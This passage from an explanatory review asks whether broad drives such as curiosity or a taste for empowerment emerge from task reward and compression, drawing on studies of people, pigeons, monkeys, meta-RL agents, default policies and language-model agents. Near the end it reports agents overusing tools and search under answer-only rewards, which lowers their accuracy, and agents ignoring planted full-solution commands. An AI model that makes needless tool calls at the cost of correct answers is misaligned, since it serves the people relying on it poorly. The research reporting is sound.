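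If Lea and Webley are right, the extra appeal of money looks like a general motive but comes from two fairly specific instincts that money happens to trigger. It has little to do with compressing the rewards of all the things money can buy. They admit that their evidence could be a "mixed bag" of minor effects with separate causes, and that other instincts might explain it as well as the two they chose.

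### Many specialised motives or a few broad ones

In the late 1980s and 1990s, evolutionary psychologists debated how specialised evolved traits should be. Donald Symons, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued against the idea that people have a general motive to maximise their reproductive success. Symons held that there can be no general problem solver because there is no general problem. Animals have to choose food, avoid predators and attract mates, and these tasks have little in common.

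Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of Domain Specificity*, argue that a learner needs some measure of success, but no single observable measure tracks fitness in every area of life. The criteria for choosing food, for example, don't work for choosing a mate. They also argue that an individual can't learn from experience what raises fitness, because the relevant patterns show up only over many lives. Suppose that 30% of children die early when their parents are close relatives, compared with 20% otherwise. A couple with four children would expect 1.2 deaths instead of 0.8, and could never detect the difference. But selection acts on thousands of families, so it can still produce an aversion to sex with people one grew up with.

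Their remaining argument is that evaluating every possible course of action by its effect on fitness would take too much computation for a mind to act in time. A person with ten possible actions every hour has a trillion possible ways to spend a twelve-hour day. Specialised mechanisms avoid this problem by limiting the choice to a few options in each kind of situation.

These arguments are strong against a drive for fitness itself, but much weaker against broad drives for things an animal can observe. A learner can tell within seconds whether it has found something new, gained control of an object or picked up a coin. A drive for any of these would also narrow the search, because the learner could look for the next coin without working out how it would affect the number of descendants it leaves. But what looks like one broad motive may still be several narrow ones. "Curiosity" could cover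 separate interests in food sources, escape routes and other people's affairs, each with its own triggers.

Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald (2005) replied to the specialists in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*. They argued that general intelligence and general learning abilities evolved because our ancestors often faced new problems, for which selection couldn't have prepared dedicated solutions. Evolved motives provide the missing measure of success. A hungry animal, for example, can tell whether an unfamiliar trick has got it food. This is a good answer to the specialists' first argument, but it mainly defends general *learning*. An animal could have a fully general ability to learn and use it to serve a dozen specific motives.

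Robert White argued more directly for a general motive in 1959. He thought that exploring, handling objects and playing all express one motive, the satisfaction of having an effect on one's surroundings, which he called *effectance*. It resembles the drive for control that researchers later built into empowered agents.

The two sides predict different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If motives are specialised, a new object should attract people only when it resembles something an old mechanism responds to, and the attraction should have that mechanism's quirks. The awkwardness of money as a gift fits this well. If people have a general motive for control or knowledge, they should pursue it in settings unlike anything their ancestors faced, and in much the same way in each. People from cultures without money soon learn to use it, but this doesn't favour either side, because anyone who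 understood what money buys would do the same.

### Do people seek empowerment?

*Little Alchemy 2* is an online game with no obvious counterpart in the environments where humans evolved. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them two at a time. Earth and fire make lava, for example, and players can combine whatever they make with other elements. The game contains 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, and the game offers no outside reward.

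Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players to combine elements. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make, which is a simple count and not the measure in bits. Combining life with clay makes a human, which can help to make 83 other elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which can help to make one.

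Players can't see these numbers, so the researchers estimated what people would expect from the meanings of the words. They trained neural networks to predict which pairs would work and what they would make, and tested the networks on pairs left out of training. They then compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the same player could have chosen. Empowerment predicted the choices with a regression weight of 0.38, and a preference for elements the player had rarely used had a weight of 0.22.

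Part of the first figure reflects a simpler preference for combinations that work. A pair that makes nothing can't empower anyone, so a player with only that preference would also seem to favour empowerment. Brändle and colleagues checked this by comparing successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. Empowerment, this time calculated from the game's actual rules, still predicted choices, but with a weight of 0.08. In another analysis that controlled for the estimated chance of success, the weight was 0.12. The researchers calculated empowerment differently each time, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the separate effect of empowerment is fairly small.

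Players were also more likely to continue after making empowering elements. Success in itself was linked to a slightly higher chance of stopping, perhaps because players liked to finish on a success.

To test how much players relied on knowing what the elements were, the researchers built two smaller versions of the game with identical rules. One kept the ordinary words and pictures, while the other scrambled the pictures and gave the elements nonsense names. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 among the 97 people who played the meaningful version and −0.05 among the 98 who played the scrambled one. Players of the scrambled version also gave up sooner, after an average of 159 attempts compared with 466 in the meaningful version. They may still have wanted empowerment, since they couldn't tell which elements would provide it.

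Brändle and colleagues describe the players as having a drive for empowerment, though their data fit equally well with players using empowerment as a strategy for discovering more elements. In their simulations, a program that knew the rules and chose empowering combinations discovered more elements in 200 moves than people did, so making empowering elements first would help anyone who wanted to discover many. In the two smaller games, players received money for new elements, and those with the meaningful version still favoured empowerment, as one would expect if it were a means to an end.

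Researchers could easily add a persistence test by telling players that their next combination will be the last. A human and an alien would then each add one element to the collection, and players could no longer make the 83 things a human leads to. Players who cared only about discoveries would have no reason to prefer the human, while players who valued possibilities might still make it. Since people may also find humans more interesting than aliens, the test would need many such pairs.

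### Information as a learned reward

The same doubt applies to curiosity about what is going to happen. Lea and Webley note that information can reward animals, but only if it is associated with a shorter wait for a reward. On that evidence, animals seek good news rather than information in general, and good news appeals to them because it predicts food, as Hull would have said.

This kind of learned appeal can be strong enough that an animal gives up most of its food. In *Suboptimal Choice Behavior by Pigeons*, Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall (2010) offered pigeons two options. The first led to food 20% of the time, and a coloured light signalled immediately whether food was coming. The second led to food 50% of the time, but its lights did not indicate whether food was coming. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, although it gave them 60% less food. They may have wanted the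 information, or the light that signalled food may have become so attractive that its rarity hardly mattered.

The monkey brain seems to handle water and information as rewards in the same way. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards* (2009), Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let monkeys choose whether to see a cue that revealed how much water they were about to get. The cue couldn't change the amount, but the monkeys chose to see it. The dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information.

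Kou Murayama (2022) builds a theory of human curiosity on this similarity in *A Reward-Learning Framework of Knowledge Acquisition*. People notice a gap in what they know, fill it, and find the new knowledge rewarding. They then expect more value from further knowledge, and each answer also reveals new gaps, so an interest can keep growing without outside reward. The theory explains how a slight curiosity about beetles or chess could become a lasting passion. It assumes that knowledge is rewarding, so it doesn't explain where that reward comes from.

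Studies of adult animals can't easily show whether a taste for advance information is inborn or learned, because such information has been useful to the animals all their lives. A monkey that chooses a useless cue could have an inborn taste for information, or a habit that it has never had reason to restrict. Raising animals where advance information never helped would distinguish the two explanations, since they should show the taste only if it is inborn.

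## Curiosity that arises from task rewards alone

Researchers can know every reward an artificial learner has received. If a network rewarded only for its tasks starts to seek information, a reward for information can't be the cause. Researchers have trained several such networks, and simple arithmetic explains why they explore.

### What one try is worth

Suppose a learner has a choice of two slot machines, or *arms*. The safe arm pays 0.6 on every pull. The other arm is new in each game and pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal chance, so a single pull reveals which kind it is. Playing safe throughout earns 0.6n over n pulls. A learner that tries the unknown arm first, and goes back to the safe one if it gets nothing, earns on average

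$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.6\,(n-1) = 0.8n - 0.3$$

With only one pull, the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.5 and the known arm 0.6, so trying the unknown arm is a mistake. With two pulls, trying the unknown arm first yields an expected total of 1.3, compared with 1.2 from staying with the known arm. With ten pulls, the totals are 7.7 and 6.

If the learner already knew which kind of arm it had, it would earn 0.8n, so the information is worth 0.2n. Finding out by pulling loses 0.3 on average, because half the time the learner gives up 0.6 and gets nothing. The gain grows with the number of pulls left, while the loss stays the same. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should call tools, credits a 1966 work by Howard with the general rule that information is worth seeking only when the expected gain from having it exceeds the loss from getting it.

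The arithmetic also provides a persistence test for curiosity. A learner that explores only as a means to reward will never try the unknown arm on the last pull, but one with a drive for information might.

### From arithmetic to a policy

An agent that forgets each pull can't benefit from any of this. On average the unknown arm pays it 0.5, so it does best to leave that arm alone. *Meta-reinforcement learning* gives the agent a memory and a reason to use it. Training draws a task at random and keeps it fixed for a block of n episodes, while the agent's memory carries over from one episode to the next. The policy then changes so as to increase the task reward over the whole block:

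$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_t r_{k,t}\right], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)$$

Here $r_{k,t}$ is the reward at step t of episode k, and h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed so far in the block. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, explain that one can treat this history as the state. "Not yet tried" and "tried, and it paid 1" are then different states, and the agent can expect more reward from the second. A pull can be worth making because of the state it leads to, just as walking to a shop is worthwhile in the coin town. The policy that earns the most reward in this enlarged problem balances exploring and exploiting optimally, although its objective has no term for information.

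Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained recurrent networks this way. On five arms with random payout rates, a network collected 78.7 rewards in 100 pulls, compared with 49.9 for random play and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians designed for such problems. With fifty arms and 500 pulls, a network collected 438.9 rewards, fewer than the 463.7 for the Gittins index.

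Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace this line of work forward to DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the Adaptive Agents Team trained AdA in a simulated 3D world with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, many with hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. AdA had one to six attempts at each task and earned reward only for meeting the goal. On unfamiliar tasks, it used early attempts to work out the hidden rules and later ones to improve its solution, adapting about as quickly as practised human players.

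Training doesn't always find such a policy, because exploring pays only if the agent acts on what it finds. Suppose a learner tries the unknown arm and goes back to the safe one after a 0, but after a 1 it chooses the winning arm only a fraction q of the time. Its gain over playing safe is

$$0.2\,q\,(n-1) - 0.1$$

Exploring raises expected reward only if q is above a half with two pulls, or above a tenth with six. A beginner with q near zero gets less reward by exploring, so training discourages exploration, and the beginner then rarely finds a winning arm to learn from. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same circularity, and *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) concludes that this kind of training can find the optimal strategy in principle but is difficult in practice. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*,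 Norman (2023) found that leading methods got stuck not exploring at all when exploring meant giving up early reward. Norman addressed this by training one policy only to explore and another only to exploit.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions for exploration to emerge from task reward. The task must recur, the agent must remember earlier episodes, and training must credit actions for rewards in later episodes. They then removed each condition in turn.

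They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight language model from Meta, to estimate the value of each action. At test time, the agent took the action with the highest estimate. The training data came from random play, which includes plenty of tries and so may have helped with the beginner's problem.

One task was a bandit with three arms, each with its own fixed probability of paying out. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where reaching the goal in t steps earned 1/t. After each episode (a single pull, in the bandit), a new task replaced the old one with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. Scores were scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent that already knows the best strategy gets 1.

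For comparison, they ran *Thompson sampling* on the bandit. This standard method draws a possible payout for each arm from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. It explores a lot at first, when the draws vary widely, and less as it learns.

| Mean block length | Bandit, trained network | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake, trained network |
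|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

Cutting the memory had a similar effect. In the bandit, the network scored 0.547 with a memory of 64 tokens (the units of text a language model reads) and −0.052 with 32. In Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, the score fell at a larger memory size, from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

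Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without recurring tasks or memory, but the bandit scores can't show this. If the arms change after every pull, or the agent can't remember which arm gave a reward, it can't beat random play on average, however much it explores. The low scores show only that exploring had stopped being useful.

The agent's recorded movements in Frozen Lake are more direct evidence. In ten trials on one grid, the agent at first stayed close to its starting square, then gradually covered more distant ones. It spent about 9% of its time in holes in the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth onwards, by which time it was mostly following paths to the goal.

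In the remaining condition, Rentschler and Roberts trained the network to maximize only the current episode's reward. Surprisingly, its bandit scores hardly changed, and its Frozen Lake score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still well above random play. They suggest that the network's value estimates vary with chance details of its context, much like random draws from a range of plausible values, so picking the highest estimate is a rough form of Thompson sampling. In support, they report that its choices on the same bandit varied a lot between trials at first, and less as it gained experience.

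A simpler explanation for at least part of the bandit result is that the learner is maximizing its expected reward on the next pull. If all payout rates are equally likely, an untried arm pays out half the time on average, while an arm that has failed on its only pull has an expected rate of one third. A learner that cares only about the next pull will therefore move on to an untried arm, even if it places no value on information. In the five-armed bandit that Duan and colleagues used, this greedy strategy collected 74.8 rewards in 100 pulls, and Thompson sampling collected 74.7.

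A choice between the safe arm and the unknown arm would distinguish the two explanations. A greedy learner with accurate estimates never tries the unknown arm, because its expected reward is 0.5 and the safe arm's is 0.6. Thompson sampling draws a value of 1 for the unknown arm half the time, so it tries that arm on half of all first pulls. It would do so even on the last pull of a game, where this lowers its expected reward by 0.05. If Rentschler and Roberts are right about the mechanism, the network has a kind of curiosity that responds to uncertainty, even when there is no time left to use what it learns.

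### Bonuses for surprise

The older way to make an agent explore is to reward it for exploring. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes early designs that rewarded an agent for observations it had failed to predict. As the agent learns to predict what it observes in a place, the reward there fades and the agent moves on.

This fails when something is impossible to predict. If an agent has to predict a coin toss, scored as 0 or 1, its best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. Suppose a new arm gives no task reward but shows a coin toss. If the agent's bonus is β times the squared error, it gets 0.25β per pull, and it prefers this arm to the safe arm once β is above 2.4. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, because a screen full of static would hold such an agent's attention indefinitely.

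One remedy is to reward *learning progress*, or how fast the prediction error falls. The agent then gets no reward from the coin toss once its prediction has settled at 0.5. Another remedy, which *MetaCURE* (2020) credits to Pathak and colleagues, is to predict only what the agent can control. *MetaCURE* itself adds a bonus for information about the current task.

Random network distillation, a method from Yuri Burda and colleagues, trains one network to predict the output of another, which has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations, and the agent receives the error as a bonus. Because the observation fully determines the numbers, the first network soon learns to predict them for both faces of a coin, and the bonus shrinks. Static that never repeats could still attract the agent, since every frame is new.

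An agent that explores only for task reward doesn't need these repairs. Knowing how the coin landed doesn't help it choose a better arm, so it has no reason to find out. Hand-built bonuses produce something closer to a general drive, because the agent receives them whether or not the information is useful. But like the empowerment rewards, they provide little evidence about whether drives form by compression, because their designers built in the motive.

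### Does the exploring stop?

Information stops being useful when the learner already has it or has no chance left to use it. As an example of the first case, Rentschler and Roberts report that some agents stopped exploring after finding the goal early by chance. A drive for novelty would have kept them visiting new squares. These agents may even have stopped too soon, since a shorter route would have earned more reward.

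Their experiment can't help with the second. A block could end after any episode with the same probability, so the expected number of remaining episodes never fell and the agent could not tell which pull would be its last. The two-arm formula still holds if n is the mean length, so exploring is worthwhile whenever the mean is above 1.5, and training gives the agent no occasion to learn to hold back from exploring.

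Binz and Schulz come closest to the last-pull test. They trained RL² networks on two-armed bandits in which the agent made four assigned pulls and then had either one free choice or six. In some games, three of the assigned pulls were on one arm and one was on the other. The networks chose the less familiar arm more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. An instrumental strategy would be expected to produce this difference, but the result doesn't rule out some leftover curiosity when only one choice remains. The networks had also trained on both one-choice and six-choice games, so they may have learned to explore less when they had one choice for the same reason that agents learned to ignore shields after training in long episodes with no monsters left.

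This experiment also tested compression, because Binz and Schulz limited each network's description length, the number of bits needed to store it. The more bits a network had, the more its choice of the less familiar arm depended on how many choices remained. In a related bandit, the networks with the tightest limits mostly followed average rewards, with a lot of noise, and made little use of their uncertainty. Tight compression therefore seems to have removed directed exploration instead of turning it into a preference for information regardless of how many choices remained, because tracking uncertainty takes more bits than a very short policy has. In people, the dependence on remaining choices also grows between ages 12 and 28, and more strongly than it grew with description length in the networks.

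### Language-model agents

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied meta-reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The model had up to three attempts at each task, wrote a reflection after each failure and received credit for later successes. In Minesweeper, it solved 44.1% of boards on the first attempt, compared with 52.0% for the best model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Within three attempts, it solved 74.4%, compared with 55.1%. Results in a simulated web shop showed the same pattern.

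This looks like the two-arm calculation, with a loss on one try and a gain over several. But exploration may not explain the whole gain, because the meta-trained model also improved more than the ordinarily trained model in Sokoban, a puzzle where the whole board is visible from the start. Some of the gain probably came from learning to correct failed plans. The meta-trained model's attempts were more varied than those of the ordinarily trained model but less varied than those of the original Qwen3-4B, so meta-training preserved existing variety rather than adding to it. To test for a drive, researchers could tell the meta-trained model that it has only one attempt and see whether its first-attempt score rises to match the ordinarily trained model's.

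Ordinary task training seems to reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) placed models in text-based worlds with no task and asked them to find out as much as they could within 100 steps. Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% of the facts on the researchers' checklist, but 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks in such worlds. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, discovered 89.5%. Because the models were told to explore, even a high score isn't evidence of a drive.

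If rewarding many tasks had given Qwen3-4B a general drive to explore, one would expect it to explore even in a world without a task. The result fits a model that explores only as a means to complete tasks, but it could also mean that the model got worse at following an instruction it had never practised. Ye and colleagues got more exploration by rewarding it directly. Mixing rewards for discoveries into training also raised success on the ordinary tasks from 73.9% to 77.2%.

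*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow up on unexpected discoveries by planting complete solutions in their working environments. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs. Some models may avoid such a command because using it looks like cheating. Even so, another model used the planted solutions less often after fine-tuning on AppWorld tasks (3.7% of runs) than after fine-tuning on a broader mix (6.3%), so narrow training may make agents less responsive to surprises.

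Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents aren't curious, because varying what an agent samples is different from choosing actions for what they will teach it. They also require that what the agent learns outlast its context window, the text it can take into account at once. The network in the Frozen Lake experiment fails that requirement because its weights stay fixed after training. A drive doesn't need to meet this requirement, though, since a motive can last even if the knowledge it leads to is soon lost.

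There is also evidence of the opposite problem, in which agents look for help they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models that could run Python code while solving maths problems, using reinforcement learning that checked only the final answer. During training, a 7-billion-parameter model's rounds of tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8, more than the researchers' estimate of the most a correct solution should need. On easy problems, a 32-billion-parameter model made about three calls per problem and was 91.8% accurate with the tool, compared with 98.1% without it.

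Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations, other than a drive, for why models give up accuracy to use a tool and so seem to fail the sacrifice test. Training did not penalize calls, so even a tiny expected gain justified one, and the models underestimated what they could work out unaided. When the researchers added a penalty of 0.05 per call, the smaller model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. A habit that a small penalty can mostly remove is a weak candidate for a lasting drive, although the penalty worked through further training, which might weaken a drive too.

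Language models also search the web and documents more than is useful. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. The tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, such as who will win an election decades from now, the models rightly declined to answer 54.7% of the time without the tool and 47.7% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini kept searching after more searches had stopped improving its answers.

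Some newer agents stop promptly once they have what they need. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to find the item that someone had mentioned in conversation, and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 made only 0.25 unnecessary tool calls on average. In that task, an agent can tell that it should stop once it finds the item. An agent given an unanswerable question has no such signal, so it may keep searching because it can't tell that there is nothing to find, rather than because it likes searching.

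## What multi-task training compresses into shared parts

Binz and Schulz limited the description length of networks that played one kind of game. A learner with many tasks can also save bits by storing a single copy of whatever the tasks have in common.

Suppose the coin learner keeps a separate policy for each of its twenty errands. Each policy needs 200 bits for finding and picking up coins, and 50 bits for the details of the errand, such as which shop to visit. The total is 20 × 250 = 5,000 bits. Now suppose the learner stores the coin routine once, and each policy calls it with a 5-bit pointer, which is enough to pick out one of 32 stored routines:

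$$200 + 20 \times (50 + 5) = 1{,}300 \text{ bits}$$

Even with two errands, sharing reduces the number of bits needed from 500 to 310. But the errands share only a skill, which runs when a policy calls it.

A slightly shorter code is closer to a drive. If every errand begins with collecting coins, the learner can drop the pointers and run the routine every time, reducing the total to 1,200 bits. It has no record of when coins are useful, because in training they always were. If one of the twenty errands doesn't need coins, the learner must store that exception. The best code for a yes-or-no choice uses log₂(1/f) bits for an answer with frequency f, so recording which errands need coins takes 5.7 bits in total. Sharing the skill saves 3,700 bits and dropping the condition saves another 100, while storing one exception adds only a few.

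### Default policies

Researchers built this kind of sharing into reinforcement learning well before 2025, mostly with small networks in grids and simulated mazes. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, trained a separate policy πᵢ for each task, together with a shared policy π₀. The shared policy learns to imitate all the task policies, and each task policy pays a penalty for departing from it:

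$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R_i(s_t,a_t) - c\,\log\frac{\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

The average of the logarithm measures the extra information needed to describe the task policy's actions to someone who knows the shared policy. Some versions add a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps the agents exploring. A shared policy of this kind is called a *default policy*, and the best-fitting one averages what the task policies do in each situation.

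In one experiment, a corridor connected two rooms, and the goal was in a different random place for each task. The default policy learned to keep moving through the corridor in whichever direction the agent was already going. Agents with this default learned much faster than agents that learned each task separately.

The penalty can also make an agent give up reward. Suppose that at a street corner the default turns towards the coins with probability 0.9, but on the current errand the other direction is better by an amount Δ. If this is the agent's only choice, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty goes the other way with odds of

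$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{\Delta/c}$$

With c = 0.1, the agent turns towards the coins more than half the time unless Δ is above 0.22. Teh and colleagues compare the default's effect to a shaping reward. The shaping rewards that Singh and colleagues described leave the best policy unchanged, but this penalty changes it for as long as the penalty applies.

A default is therefore like a drive in that it can act before the learner knows its task, and overriding it carries a penalty. The default's behaviour depends on what it can observe. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) hides the goal from the default, which then learns behaviour that is useful across goals.

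Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, hid nothing and put a price on complexity instead. Their method follows the *minimum description length* principle, which favours the hypothesis H that makes this sum smallest for data D:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Here L is a length in bits. The data are the actions of the best policies for all the tasks, and the hypothesis is the default. In the coin town, the first term would be the length of the routine, 200 bits, and the second would be the length of the details of the errands. To keep the first term small, the method adds noise to the default network's connections and rewards the network for tolerating more noise. A connection that works despite heavy noise carries little information, so the network can work without it.

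They tested the method in a grid with four rooms. For the first 20,000 episodes the goal was always in one of two rooms, and for the next 20,000 it was in one of the other two. The default could observe the goal but learned to ignore it, and typically headed for the nearest door. Agents with this default adapted to the new rooms faster than agents whose default had no complexity penalty, because the unpenalised default had overfitted to the old goals. Manually hiding the goal from the default worked about as well as the penalty.

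Without the complexity penalty, the default in a cart-and-pole task essentially copied the behavior learned on the previous task, so an agent that had just learned to balance the pole never learned to swing it up from below.

The door-seeking default is close to what the compression idea predicts. Training on many narrow goals produced one broad tendency, the penalty on complexity helped produce it, and it carried over to new goals. To test whether the tendency persists, researchers could put the goal in the room where the agent starts and check whether the agent still moves towards the door first. The default would bias it towards the door, but the task policy still receives the goal as input and can override the default if the reward is large enough.

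### Defaults that outlast their use

In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022) used the same method to model habits in people and animals. They trained an agent to go to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one goal more often than the other. The trained agent followed the cue, but when they removed the network that overrides the default, it ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent goal.

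The penalty for overriding a default also affected which tasks the agent chose. In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word printed in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and has to name the ink colour. The default response is to read the word. When Moskovitz and colleagues let the agent choose between two versions of the task, it preferred the one where the word and the ink conflicted less often, as people do.

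The closest test of persistence was a simulation of lever pressing. At first the agent received rewards only for pressing, and later it received them whether it pressed or not. The longer it had trained under the first rule, the longer it kept pressing under the second, as animals do. Removing the default weakened the effect. The overriding network can adapt quickly, but after long training the default also favours pressing, and the penalty discourages other actions.

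These habits show persistence, and the choice of an easier task suggests that an agent would make some sacrifice to avoid overriding them. But they are narrow, covering one destination and one lever. The agent acquired them because they were frequent, not because they were useful for many different things. The researchers also built the penalty into the objective. An agent trained only for reward has no such explicit penalty, so the simulations show how compression could preserve a habit, but not how often it does.

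### Spending bits at decision points

If a default produced a taste for keeping options open, it should show up at junctions and doorways, where an agent can still reach many goals. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, studied such places directly. They trained agents to earn reward while letting their actions depend as little as possible on the goal:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, I(A;G \mid S)$$

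The second term is the information that an agent's action A carries about its goal G in a given situation S. In a corridor where every goal requires walking on, this information is zero. Goyal and colleagues call the places where the agent departs from its default *decision states*. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, every route runs along the stem, and the only decision state is where the stem meets the crossbar.

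The information penalty helped agents generalise. In one task, an agent had to find an object in one of the rooms around its starting room. Agents trained in small rooms and were tested in rooms of two larger sizes. With the penalty, they succeeded in 81% and 61% of the tests, compared with 44% and 24% for the same network without it. The agents with the penalty had learned to keep to the middle of each room and go straight from doorway to doorway.

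At the earlier junction, with L on the left and a hub with three exits on the right, this kind of compression does not create a preference for having options, because the penalty is the same for all four end states. A learner that knows its task goes right in 75% of tasks, so its default does the same. Relative to that default, going left takes 2 bits and going right takes log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. Choosing an exit at the hub takes another log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so reaching any of the end states on the right also takes exactly 2 bits.

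If L is the rewarded end state in 80% of tasks, the default usually goes left, towards the side with fewer options. A default goes where the tasks often lead. Some of these places will also have high empowerment, like the gap in the wall in the experiments by Ji and colleagues, but that isn't why the default goes there.

Goyal and colleagues trained agents to seek out decision states, but they had to add a reward for it. They froze a trained network and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting states where the old network used a lot of information about the goal. The bonus shrank with repeated visits. In five-room mazes, the new agent succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard curiosity bonus and 0% for a bonus based only on visit counts. The original training had penalised the use of information about the goal, so although compression identified the decision states, if anything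 it gave the agent a reason to avoid them.

### Subgoals found by compressing solutions

Other methods compress solutions by dividing them into reusable parts. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, asked which set of subroutines best helps an agent find the shortest route between any two places. They proved that the best set also gives the shortest code for all those routes.

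Suppose an agent has four moves at each place. Choosing a move takes 2 bits, so a route of ten moves takes 20 bits. Adding two subroutines gives the agent six options, so each choice takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If one subroutine covers all ten moves, the whole route takes 2.6 bits once the agent has stored that subroutine. A subroutine the agent seldom uses saves almost nothing and slightly increases the bits needed for every other choice.

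This explains their results in a grid of rooms, where many routes pass through doorways but few pass through corners. An agent with subroutines for reaching the doorways learned a new route much faster than an agent without subroutines, while one with subroutines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly.

People also pick out such places. Forty students learned the layout of a town with ten locations by seeing only which locations were next to each other. Each location had three neighbours, and two locations formed a bridge between the halves of the town. The students then chose a site for a bus stop, which they could travel to from anywhere when making paid deliveries. After adjusting for chance, they chose a bridge location 4.4 times as often as any other kind.

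This choice makes sense for someone who doesn't yet know where the deliveries will go, so it resembles the late-informed learner's choice of the hub. In another experiment, 21 people saw a start and a destination and judged whether a third location lay on the shortest route between them. They gave correct answers faster when the third location was the bottleneck, and in some of those trials the bottleneck wasn't on the route. People can evidently use the bottleneck to organise a plan and still recognise when it doesn't help.

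In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, the optimal solutions are given in advance. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, trained networks to find the subroutines, or skills, from recorded behaviour. Their method, LOVE, minimises the product of the number of skills per recording and the average number of bits needed to name each skill. In the recordings, an agent collected three objects in order from a grid with ten kinds of object. With one skill per kind, a recording can be described by naming three skills at 3.3 bits each, or about 10 bits in total. Describing twenty steps individually, with five possible actions at each, could take 46 bits.

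Each skill LOVE learned consisted of moving to an object and picking it up. The divisions between skills were scored on how well they matched the points where the agent finished with one object and turned to the next, and LOVE scored 0.92 out of 1. Methods without the compression term scored at most 0.36. When new tasks required five objects and gave a reward only at the end, only LOVE's agent learned to earn the reward.

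However, LOVE counts only the bits for naming skills, not for storing them. If each of the 2,000 recordings were its own skill, naming the skill would take about 11 bits per recording, almost as few as the useful solution takes. Jiang and colleagues rely on neural networks' bias towards simple solutions to keep the skills short. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) adds a limit on the number of skills.

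The benefit also depends on whether the solutions have anything in common. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) compared how much experience agents needed with and without LOVE's skills. In CompILE2, where solutions compress well, agents with the skills needed 0.00023 times as much experience as agents without them. The ratio was 0.64 in a sliding-tile puzzle and 0.73 in a small Rubik's cube, whose solutions compress even less.

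A skill for picking up objects is general, but an agent with LOVE's skills still decides when to use them. The more recent *SkillZip* (2026) explicitly preserves this distinction when it compresses the written instructions that AI agents save for reuse. It may not merge identical-looking clauses that apply under incompatible conditions, or delete a rule just because it appears once. These restrictions would prevent the 1,200-bit shortcut in the coin town, where the routine lost its condition.

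### Why tasks may stay separate

Sharing can also make each task harder to learn. Suppose two tasks share a weight w. One has loss (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the other has loss (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. At w = 0 the two gradients are equal and opposite, so training stops there, and each task has a loss of 1. With separate weights, both losses would fall to 0.

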